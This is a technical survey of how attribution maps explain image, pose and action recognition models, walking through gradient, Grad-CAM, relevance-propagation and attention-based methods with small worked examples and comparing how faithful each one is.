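# How the decisions of visual recognition models are explained, for images, actions and body pose, and how the explanations are compared

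## What is being explained: image classes, body joints and actions

Visual recognition models are programs that take in images or video and output the name of an object, the positions of a person's joints, or the action under way. Nearly all of them are neural networks. Engineers adjust a network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of labelled examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) gives the number of parameters as 25 million for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 632 million for ViT-H, a larger and later one. Nobody can work out why a photograph was labelled "boat" by reading through these numbers. Most explanation methods therefore score each part of the input image by how much it contributed to the output, and show the scores as colours over the image.

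Researchers developed most of these explanation methods for image classifiers. Pose models and action recognisers use much the same networks, but a pose model outputs joint positions instead of class scores, and an action recogniser takes a sequence of frames or poses instead of a single image. Both differences affect how the models' decisions can be explained.

### Three tasks, by input and output

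An image classifier takes one picture and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. A common list comes from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The raw numbers, or logits, can take any value. The softmax formula turns them into positive shares that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. With only three classes, logits of 4 for boat, 2 for train and 1 for horse become shares of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding ten to all three logits leaves the shares exactly as they were.

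A human pose model takes a picture of a person and returns the positions of body landmarks, called keypoints or joints. *ViTPose* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) follows a common procedure. A separate detector first finds each person. The pose network then receives a crop of 256 by 192 pixels and returns 17 grids of 64 by 48 cells, one grid per joint. Each grid is called a joint heatmap, and each of its cells holds a score for the joint being there. A fixed decoding step then computes the joint's position from the peak. The training data have only one correct pixel per joint, which developers usually blur into a small Gaussian bump (*RSPose*, 2025).

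The 17 landmarks come from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and are on the face and limbs. Human3.6M, another standard dataset, also has 17 landmarks, but they include the pelvis, spine, thorax and neck, so a COCO model's output does not match them. *MEOM* (2026) describes the retraining this requires.

Other pose models return coordinates directly instead of grids, with 34 numbers for 17 joints in a flat image. According to *ER-Pose* (2026), heatmap models have had the better reputation for accuracy because a grid can express uncertainty about a position. Direct regression is still in use, and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) presents a current real-time model of that kind. Explanation methods that start from the peak of a joint heatmap can't be used on direct regression models, because these models produce no heatmap.

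An action recogniser takes a short clip and returns class scores, just as an image classifier does for an image. Kinetics, the dataset used in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (2017), has 400 classes of human action. The clip is a stack of frames, typically 8 to 64 according to the survey *Video Transformers* (2022), often at 224 by 224 pixels each. The model in *MVAFormer* (2025) takes 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second, or about two seconds of video.

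Some action recognisers receive joint positions instead of pixels. The network in Yan, Xiong and Lin (2018), *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, receives a sequence of skeletons, which are the coordinates of every joint in every frame. Each skeleton has 18 joints when a pose model estimates the positions from ordinary video, and 25 in a dataset with three-dimensional tracking. Because the skeletons contain no background, a swimming pool behind a swimmer cannot raise the score for "swimming". Mistakes by the pose model can still lower that score.

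### What happens inside the networks

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, often three by three, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever a certain local pattern appears, such as a horizontal edge. Each layer has many weight grids, which each produce a feature map, and the next layer repeats the operation on those maps. Pooling steps between layers shrink the maps, so a single cell in a late layer depends on a large part of the image and can respond to a whole wheel or a face. Late feature maps keep the rough layout of the picture, which makes them useful for explanations. Yan and colleagues adapt the operation to skeletons. Their network combines each joint with the joints attached to it and with the same joint in the frames before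 and after.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network then mixes the tokens through an operation called attention. For each token, it uses the picture to compute weights over all the tokens, then takes a weighted average of their contents. A patch in the top left corner can therefore affect one in the bottom right within a single layer, while small convolutions need many layers to connect them. An extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch. It gathers information layer by layer, and the last step computes the class scores from it alone.

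Video transformers do the same with blocks of space and time. In *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022), each block covers 16 by 16 pixels across two frames, so a clip of 16 frames becomes 1,568 tokens.

Pose models often reuse the main body of an existing network, called the backbone, and change only the final layers. ViTPose uses the whole 16 by 12 grid of patch features from a vision transformer instead of a single class token. It doubles the grid's height and width twice, then computes the 17 joint heatmaps from the result.

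This report refers often to the gradient of an output with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the output would rise if that value alone rose a little. Training uses gradients with respect to the parameters, and the same software can compute the pixel gradients with little computation. A steep gradient means that the output is sensitive to the pixel, but the pixel may have contributed little to it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed gradients for a network that plays the video game Breakout. The values were higher around the ball than on it, and they peaked at places where there was no ball but where one would have changed the network's estimate most.

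### The attribution map and its target

Fel defines an attribution method as a function Φ that takes a model f and an input x and returns one number for every input variable, with higher numbers for variables that matter more. In this definition the model outputs a single number, but real models output many, such as 34 coordinates, 1,000 class scores, or some 52,000 cells in a set of 17 joint heatmaps. The definition therefore also needs a rule s that reduces the output to the one number to be explained, called the target. An attribution map is then Φ(f, x, s), and a different target gives a different map, even for the same model and picture. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) point out in *Attribution Through the Decoder* that the standard methods all work on a single number in this way, however much they differ internally.

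For an image classifier, the output to explain is easy to choose. If the question is why an image was classified as "boat", the target is the boat score. This score can be either the logit or the probability after softmax. A feature of the image that raises every logit by the same amount gets credit if the target is the logit but none if it is the probability, and it cannot change the predicted class. The target is just as easy to choose for action recognition models, but their maps have more positions to fill. A 16-frame clip has about 800,000 pixel positions, and a skeleton sequence needs a score for each joint in each frame.

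Suppose a pose model has put the left wrist in the wrong place and an engineer wants to know why. A map explaining the height of the peak in the wrist's joint heatmap would show what made the model confident of a wrist at that spot. A map explaining the horizontal coordinate would show what pushed the prediction left or right, but would miss anything that pushed it up or down. Adding the two coordinates doesn't solve this, because movements can cancel in the sum. Vertical coordinates in images usually count downwards, so if a patch of background shifts the prediction five pixels to the right and five pixels up, the sum stays the same and the map attributes nothing to the patch, even though it moved the wrist by about seven pixels. A sum over all 34 coordinates gives movements even more ways to cancel.

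Attribution can also go wrong when a decoder discards part of the network's output. Bin Zaqy and Bent give the example of a model that estimates where a person is looking. The network returns an arrow, and the decoder keeps only its direction. An attribution method that starts from the arrow's raw numbers can credit pixels that only made the arrow longer.

The word "heatmap" is used in two ways. Xu and colleagues use it for the output of a pose model, while Lapuschkin and colleagues, like many others who write about explanations, use it for the attribution map. A bright patch on a picture of a knee may therefore show where a model placed the knee, or which pixels led the model to place it there. From here on, "joint heatmap" always means a pose model's output, and "attribution map", for which "saliency map" is a common synonym, always means an explanation.

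### One prediction or the whole model

An attribution map explains one prediction for one picture. Other methods explain the model as a whole. Fel describes feature visualisation, which searches for an image that excites a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible, and concept methods, which look for a direction in the network's internal numbers that matches a property such as "striped". Many attribution maps taken together can also help explain a model as a whole. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the maps for the horse photographs in one benchmark and found that a single classifier used four strategies to recognise horses. In one it relied on the horse and its rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two it relied on a small source tag printed in the corner of the photograph, with one strategy for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

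Methods also differ in the access they need. Those that use gradients, feature maps or attention weights require the network's internals. Black-box methods only query the model. They hide part of the image, run the model again and record how much the target changes. They work on any model that accepts images, including a commercial one available only through an interface, but they need many runs.

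### A boat and the water around it

The source tag example is part of a larger study, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns statistically and does not use a neural network. Both did well on boats. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the true boats above everything else, was 77 per cent for the network and 71 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier. Each score was above that classifier's average over all classes, and neither looks suspicious.

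The attribution maps for the network marked the outline of the boat, while those for the Fisher vector classifier marked the water along the bottom of the picture in almost every boat photograph. In the Fisher vector maps, boats that reached below the horizon even received negative scores because they covered up water. When the researchers tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the outline of the wreck still counted towards "boat" in the network, but the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "aeroplane".

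The evidence about the water consists mostly of the maps themselves, plus one telling photograph. The evidence for the horse class is stronger because it comes from changing the images, so it does not depend on trusting the maps. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. When the researchers removed it from one of them, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse. Newer models can have the same problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that a classifier built on CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, owed part of its accuracy to a logo in the lower left corner.

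Most people who see the water map will think something has gone wrong, and they may well blame the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language models, distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually did, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. If the Fisher vector classifier did rely on the water, the water map is faithful but implausible, and a map that marked the hull would convince people while misrepresenting what the classifier did. For the convolutional network, the explanation happens to be both faithful and plausible, and a reader who has seen only such cases could easily confuse the two properties.

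The mix-up has practical consequences. Researchers often measure plausibility by how closely an explanation matches the parts people have marked as important, as Jacovi and Goldberg note in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). The water map fails on that measure because it exposes the fault. Faithfulness is much harder to measure, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and check a map against it. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating such tests for language models as an open problem.

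The water map raises three questions that shape the rest of the subject. How does a method get from the word "boat" back to particular pixels? Is the map right that the score depended on the water? What does a person learn from the map? Someone who has understood it should expect the classifier to fail on a boat on a trailer, an example from Samek and Müller's *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Experiments are needed to test whether people do draw such conclusions. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and warns that automated measures of a map's quality typically diverge from how well people perform with it.

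## Attribution from gradients, activations and attention

One large family of attribution methods traces a score, such as the one for "boat", back to the pixels using the network's gradients, feature maps or attention weights. Most of these methods are fast because they need only one run of the network and one backward pass. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed 13 attribution methods on eight networks. Nearly all the methods in this family took between 20 and 60 milliseconds per picture, while a method that covers up the picture piece by piece took 11 seconds. However, each method in the family depends on some feature of the network's design that many newer networks lack.

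### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient method takes the gradient of the target with respect to the image and drops the sign:

M(x) = |∂f(x)/∂x|

Here f is the target, such as the boat logit. The method assumes that a pixel's contribution can be measured by the slope of f with respect to that pixel at this one image. This is nearly right in a linear model, where the slope for each input is its weight, and the weight times the input's value is exactly what that input adds to the output. A common variant, Input×Gradient, therefore multiplies each slope by the pixel's value.

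Because networks are not linear, the gradient can be zero where the evidence is strongest. In a simple example, x is the amount of boat-like detail in the picture and the output is f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both the plain gradient and Input×Gradient give the input no credit, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A softmax share flattens in much the same way as it approaches 1. When the share for "boat" is 0.999, a small rise in the boat logit raises the share by only about a thousandth as much, which is one reason to explain the logit instead.

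Gradients also vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, so the maps look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the gradients:

M(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ∂f(x + εₙ)/∂x

where each εₙ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. The result describes the network's average behaviour around the image, which may differ from its behaviour at the image. Averaging doesn't help with flat stretches, either. A little noise around x = 2 leaves min(x, 1) just as flat, and SmoothGrad gives 0 again.

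### Integrated Gradients

*Integrated Gradients* gets past the flat stretch by looking at the whole way there. The method comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information", such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

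IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. For f(x) = min(x, 1) with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the path passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path, until 2α reaches 1, and 0 for the second half. The integral of the slope over α is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 − 0 gives an attribution of 1. This equals the change in output from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1.

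Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Four points are enough in this example. The slopes at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. A real network needs more points, and each one requires another backward pass. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues measured about half a second per picture for Integrated Gradients.

The match between attribution and change in output holds in general. Its name is completeness:

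Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness puts the scores in the same unit as the logit. If the scores of the hull's pixels add up to 3, the hull accounts for 3 points of the difference in the boat logit between this photograph and a black image. Plain gradient scores can't be read this way. Completeness also implies a weaker property called sensitivity, which requires that if the image and the baseline differ in only one input and their outputs differ, that input must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates sensitivity for the function min(x, 1), because the gradient is zero when x is above 1.

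*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains the other properties that Integrated Gradients satisfies. An input with no effect on the output gets an attribution of zero. The attributions for a weighted average of several models are the same weighted average of each model's attributions. Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they are built differently.

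There are proofs that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a list of such properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The choice of path can change the attributions considerably. For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and let both inputs go from 0 to 1. On the straight line, each input receives 0.5. If x₁ rises first and x₂ second, x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 1, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. In both cases, the attributions sum to 1. The straight line treats interchangeable inputs alike, which is a sensible fairness convention, but nothing in the network requires it.

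The baseline matters even more in practice. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero. A black hull on grey water would vanish from the map no matter how strongly the network relied on it. Some work on pose models uses a blurred copy of the photograph instead, which avoids this problem but gives zero attribution to regions that blurring leaves unchanged, such as an even sky. Both baselines produce maps that satisfy completeness, but the first map explains how the network's output differs between the photograph and a black image, while the second explains how it differs between the photograph and its blurred copy.

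### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, at the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, instead of going all the way to the pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) presents it as a method for a wide range of convolutional networks and for any target with a gradient, including the score of a caption. The computation has two steps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

M = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, Z is its number of cells, and the map's weight αₖ is the average gradient over the map. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a network ends in two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first might respond to hulls and the second to wheels, and the average gradients of the boat score are 0.5 for the first and −1 for the second.

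| Cell | First map | Second map | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph and lays it on top, highlighting the top of the photograph. The two bottom cells look identical, although the evidence for and against "boat" balanced out in one and the other had only evidence against it.

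Many convolutional classifiers average each feature map into a single number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. All cells of a map then have the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. The cells of the weighted sum in the table add up to 3 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 2, which is the class score apart from a constant. After the ReLU they add up to 4, which doesn't correspond to anything in the network. If other layers come between the feature maps and the score, the gradients differ from cell to cell, and averaging them loses these differences.

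Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. A typical last layer has 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid smooths its edges, and a viewer may mistake a smooth blob around a boat for a computed outline. A sharper map would still face Fel's objection to attribution maps in general, which is that they show where the relevant evidence is but not what the model detects there. If the map highlights the bow, the network may be responding to its shape, its paint or the registration number.

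### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation treats the score as a fixed amount to be shared out. It divides the score among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and continues down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues designed it in 2015 for image classifiers. In the general form that *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) sets out, the shares, called relevance, must have the same total in every layer. For an image classifier, that total is the class score:

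Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l) = Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer l + 1) = f(x)

This is the conservation principle. It resembles completeness, but it involves no baseline image and applies at each layer, not only at the pixels.

Each type of layer needs a rule for the division, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. An activation step that changes values one at a time passes the relevance through unchanged. In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, the basic rule rewards each input in proportion to the amount it added. If zᵢⱼ is the amount that input j adds to neuron i, and zᵢ is the sum of these amounts, then

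Rⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ / (zᵢ + ε) × Rᵢ

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 receives 3, 1 and −3.9, which add up to 0.1. With ε at zero, the three inputs get 60, 20 and −78. The total is correct and the shares are useless. An ε of 0.1 halves the shares, but it also loses half of the relevance.

Other rules produce less extreme shares by favouring positive evidence. The γ-rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing. With γ = 0.25 and positive input values, the amounts become 3.75, 1.25 and −3.9, and the shares become 6.8, 2.3 and −7.1. The z⁺-rule drops the negative amounts and gives shares of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Both sets of shares add up to 2, as does the earlier, more extreme set, so a user can't choose among them by checking conservation.

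Relevance propagation can also assign different shares to the inputs of two networks that compute the same function. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients had already shown this lack of implementation invariance. For example, suppose one network computes a + b directly. At a = b = 1, the output is 2 and the z⁺-rule gives each input 1. A second network first computes 2a + b and a, then subtracts the second from the first. Its output is the same, but the rule gives all the relevance to 2a + b and then two thirds of that to a, so a gets 1.33 and b gets 0.67.

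Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who cares only about how the output responds to the input should want the same map for both networks. If a faithful explanation must reflect the steps a model took, different maps might be justified for networks that reach the same answer by different steps, but only if the rule tracks those steps. The z⁺-rule gives no relevance to the subtraction that distinguishes the second network, so it does not meet that condition.

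### Why transformers need other methods

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the key of token j to get an attention logit Zᵢⱼ, and softmax turns these logits into the attention weights Aᵢⱼ. The layer uses these weights to average the values, which gives Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ for token i, where vⱼ is the value of token j. Most transformers run several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned weights.

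The original vision transformer computes the class score from the class token, so Grad-CAM's weighted sum no longer equals the score. The patch tokens also cannot affect the score after the last block, so their gradients there are zero and a Grad-CAM map would be blank. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues avoid this in the usual way, by taking the patch tokens as they enter the last block. By then, the eleven earlier blocks of a standard model have mixed the tokens, so a high value in one cell may depend heavily on pixels elsewhere.

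Grad-CAM often gives sensible maps for transformers, but it fails badly on EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation. Two papers with the same first author give different reasons. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) says that linear attention leaves no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. The benchmark study *Does Explainability Transfer?* inspected the network and found an ordinary 7-by-7 map. Over 20 images, the map's values varied much less from place to place than those of Swin, another transformer. The study concludes that linear attention spreads information so evenly that the peak lands in the wrong place. This second explanation has better evidence because it rests on an inspection of the network, though 20 images is a small sample.

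Grad-CAM++, a popular refinement, has more trouble because it weights each cell by a ratio of higher-order derivatives, and the denominator can approach zero when attention connects every token with every other. Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a defined map for 78 of 100 images on MaxViT, a transformer that combines local attention with attention across a sparse grid.

#### Attention rollout

Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation, but those in the last layer are misleading on their own, because by then each token already contains material from others. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to follow the mixing from the first layer to the last. It averages the attention matrices of the heads, mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the share of each token that bypasses attention, and multiplies the layers together:

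Rₗ = ½(Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

The map is the class token's row in the final matrix. For example, a network might have two layers and two patches. In the first layer, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, while patch 2 and the class token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token attends only to patch 1. The last layer's weights attribute everything to patch 1. Rollout leaves 0.5 with the class token and gives each patch 0.25, because half of patch 1's representation came from patch 2 after the first layer.

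The rollout formula contains no class score, so for a photograph of a boat and a horse it produces the same map for "boat", for "horse" and for any class not in the picture. The map can show which patches reached the class token, but not how the final layer used them. The formula also omits the values, so a patch with a large attention weight counts fully even if its value vector is close to zero. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) states that rollout assumes tokens keep their identities and combine linearly according to the attention weights. This assumption leaves out the layers between the attention steps, which transform each token nonlinearly.

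*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges that rollout's map is not specific to a class, but keeps the method on the grounds that it reads the network's routing of information more directly than a gradient does. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes a narrower claim, treating the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of the network's exact internal states. Rollout is a reasonable tool for that purpose, but it doesn't explain why a picture got the label "boat". It also doesn't carry over easily to models that generate text. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to one, large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches.

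#### AttnLRP

Relevance propagation starts from a class score, but its older rules don't cover products of two factors that both depend on the image, such as attention weights times values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that some early versions for transformers also applied relevance rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the layers between them.

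AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, supplies the missing rules. Where a layer multiplies attention weights by values, half of the relevance goes to the weights and half to the values. To get from the weights back to the attention logits, AttnLRP replaces softmax with its tangent at the current point. The formula that Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues give for this step simplifies to

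R(Zᵢⱼ) = Zᵢⱼ × (R(Aᵢⱼ) − Aᵢⱼ Σₖ R(Aᵢₖ))

A positive logit gets positive relevance if its attention weight received more than its proportional share. The logits are themselves products of queries and keys, so the same halving rule applies. Software can run the whole procedure as one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a gradient, with altered derivatives at the nonlinear steps.

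The softmax rule does not conserve relevance among the logits. Suppose a token has logits of 2.2 and 0 for two patches, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and these weights have relevance 1 and 0. The first logit gets 2.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.22 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.78 goes to the constant term of the tangent, which corresponds to no patch.

Both rollout and AttnLRP are made for transformers in which every token attends to every other through softmax, but many current designs work differently. Swin restricts attention to small windows that shift between layers, and gradually merges neighbouring patches. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before comparing them with the queries. MaxViT alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid over the whole image, MobileViT mixes attention with convolutions, and EfficientViT drops softmax. None of the versions in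 the benchmark by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues has a class token, so they lack the attention row that rollout uses. The published AttnLRP software has no rules for their attention layers. The researchers could apply the two methods to only one of their seven transformers and left the other table cells empty, reasoning that a generic substitute would have tested a different algorithm.

### Keeping the evidence against a class

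The ReLU in Grad-CAM threw away the −2 in the table above. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, argue that such values are informative, and their method, BiCAM, keeps them. For patch j in one layer, it computes

maskⱼ = Σₕ (vₕⱼ · wₕ) αₕⱼ

where h runs over the heads, vₕⱼ is the patch's value, αₕⱼ is the attention that the class token pays to the patch, and wₕ is the gradient of the class score with respect to what the class token collects in that head. The product of v and w measures whether the patch's content pushes the score up or down, and α measures how much of that content gets through. BiCAM thus fills two gaps in rollout, which contains neither the values nor the class. It also has no need for Grad-CAM's averaging over cells, because it takes the gradient at a single token. The method adds up the masks of the last two thirds of the layers, without a ReLU at any point.

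In one of Su and Luo's examples, a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra. For the class "tusker", the elephant gets positive scores and the zebra negative ones, shown in blue. For "zebra", the signs swap. A negative score means that a tiny change in that direction would lower the class score. Removing the zebra is not a tiny change, so Su and Luo rule out reading its negative scores as evidence that the model would be surer of the elephant without it. The same warning applies to every method here that relies on gradients, but signed maps make the mistake easier.

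For BiCAM, Su and Luo chose 8 of 12 layers and a setting that softens the attention weights, because that combination matched the objects' outlines best. In their own faithfulness test, which removes patches in order of their scores and measures how the output changes, using all 12 layers did slightly better, and so did a still softer setting. They therefore tuned BiCAM to agree with where people see the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

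Su and Luo also divide the sum of the positive scores by the sum of the negative ones, ignoring the sign. In the Grad-CAM table this ratio would be 4 to 2. They report that it rises when an attacker has altered a picture imperceptibly to fool the model, and they propose using it to detect such attacks. However, they apply their threshold to the difference between the attacked picture and its clean original, which a deployed system would not have.

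### Splitting a transformer's gradient

Gradients for transformers are often noisy and show a grid pattern that follows the patches. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace part of the noise to the way a transformer's layers work. Most of them multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input. An attention layer, for instance, averages the tokens with weights that it has computed from the same tokens. Such a layer has the form F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is the transformation in force for this input and B is a constant. The product rule splits its derivative in two:

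derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L(X)) X

The first term, the effective transformation, describes what the layer did to this input. The second, the operator variation, describes how that transformation would change if the input changed slightly. For example, f(x) = x² can be written as x times x, with the first factor in the role of L. At x = 3, the output is 9 and the derivative is 6, with each term contributing 3. Input×Gradient gives 3 × 6 = 18, twice the output, while multiplying the input by the first term alone gives 3 × 3 = 9, which equals the output.

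DAVE keeps the first term and drops the second in every layer by treating attention weights, normalisation factors and similar quantities as constants during the backward pass. It then rotates the picture by random angles of up to 20 degrees, computes the effective transformation for each rotated copy, and turns the results back before averaging them. Patterns tied to the patch grid don't rotate with the picture, so they largely cancel, while a pattern tied to the boat remains. DAVE also adds a little noise to each copy, as SmoothGrad does, and finally multiplies the average by the input. Wróbel and colleagues use 50 samples per map, and each needs its own forward and backward pass.

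DAVE's cleaner maps can omit some of what influences a prediction. Suppose a patch of wake behind a boat matters only because it directs the network's attention to the hull. With the attention weights held constant, the map leaves out that influence and attributes the prediction to the hull. The rotation step also filters out grid patterns. Wróbel and colleagues accept that these patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because they are much the same for every picture and reveal little about any one prediction. That is reasonable for explaining what distinguishes one photograph from others, but the maps are incomplete for a reader who wants to know everything the network used.

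### Conserving relevance across transformer designs

HiLRP, by Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, provides the missing rules for newer transformers. It reduces attention layers and the layers that shrink the grid to four types of operation, with one rule for each, rather than deriving new rules for every design.

| Operation | Examples | What happens to the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling, merging of patches | Inputs share it in proportion to what they add, with the γ-rule |
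| Product of two image-dependent factors | Attention weights times values | One factor counts as fixed, and all relevance goes to the other |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation | The divisor or gate counts as fixed |
| Reordering | Cutting into windows, shifting, joining heads | Each share moves with its value |

If each step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of steps, so a new design built from these four needs no new proof. Patch merging in Swin, for example, concatenates four neighbouring tokens and multiplies them by a matrix, which is a reordering followed by a linear map. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) had pursued the same aim at a lower level, by applying relevance rules to the elementary operations that the software records as it runs a network.

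The third rule prevents an error that a user would hardly notice. A normalisation step divides by a quantity computed from the inputs, so doubling all the inputs leaves the output unchanged. For any such function, the Input×Gradient scores sum to zero. Take a/(a + b) with a = 3 and b = 1. The output is 0.75, but the scores are 3/16 for a and −3/16 for b. If the divisor is treated as a constant 4, the scores are 0.75 for a and 0 for b, which sum to the output.

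When Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues ran AttnLRP without the missing rules on five newer transformers, the relevance at the input summed to zero for four of them and to about three times the class score for Swin. The maps still peaked on the object in most pictures, so judging them by eye would not have revealed the problem.

HiLRP differs from AttnLRP even on the original transformer. It treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all relevance through the values, whereas AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the weights and the values. In the researchers' comparison, HiLRP's approach preserved 82 per cent of the relevance, against 29 per cent with AttnLRP's softmax rule. On the plain transformer ViT-B, however, the peaks fell on the object more often with the softmax rule. Like DAVE, HiLRP attributes nothing to a patch whose only effect is to change the attention weights.

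The claim of conservation also needs qualifying. It holds to within rounding error for the tokens, in the operations that the proofs cover, but by the time the relevance reaches the pixels, it adds up to only 13 to 77 per cent of the class score, depending on the network. The researchers attribute the loss to the γ-rule in the first layers, which they use because the maps are noisy without it. A user can't read a pixel's score as its share of the boat logit when up to 87 per cent of the logit is missing from the map. On the larger of the two EfficientViT models, the total also depends on the value of γ, which the theory doesn't determine. MobileViT falls outside the four types because it normalises over the entire picture, and the researchers left it out of their conservation results. HiLRP still improves on maps that add up to zero, and its software reports the total at each stage, so a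 user can see how much relevance has been lost.

### When the output is text

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in text, one token at a time, often after a passage of written reasoning. A patch of the picture can therefore influence the answer indirectly, through a chain of words in the reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an important patch on an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 when scored by its direct contribution, and 51st when scored by the single strongest path through the reasoning. The paper's method, VTRACE, adds up all paths and ranked the patch 2nd. It first fills a matrix W with a score for every pair of tokens. To compute a score, it takes the earlier token's contribution through attention, subtracts the average for that kind of token (image or text), and measures how far the result points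 in the same direction as the total update to the later token. W is then scaled so that its largest entry is about 1. W² covers paths with one token in between, W³ covers those with two, and the sum over all lengths has a closed form, R = γW + γ²W² + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I, where γ sets how much long paths count and is unrelated to the γ in relevance propagation. Text tokens tend to outrank image patches in a joint ranking, so VTRACE then rescales the image scores. It masks the picture, the prompt and both together, measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes each time, and divides the joint effect between picture and prompt by averaging over the two orders in which they could be added. This rescaling ties the balance between picture and text to the model's behaviour, but the ranking of patches within the picture still depends on W, which keeps only positive contributions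 through attention, so VTRACE can't show that a patch counted against the answer.

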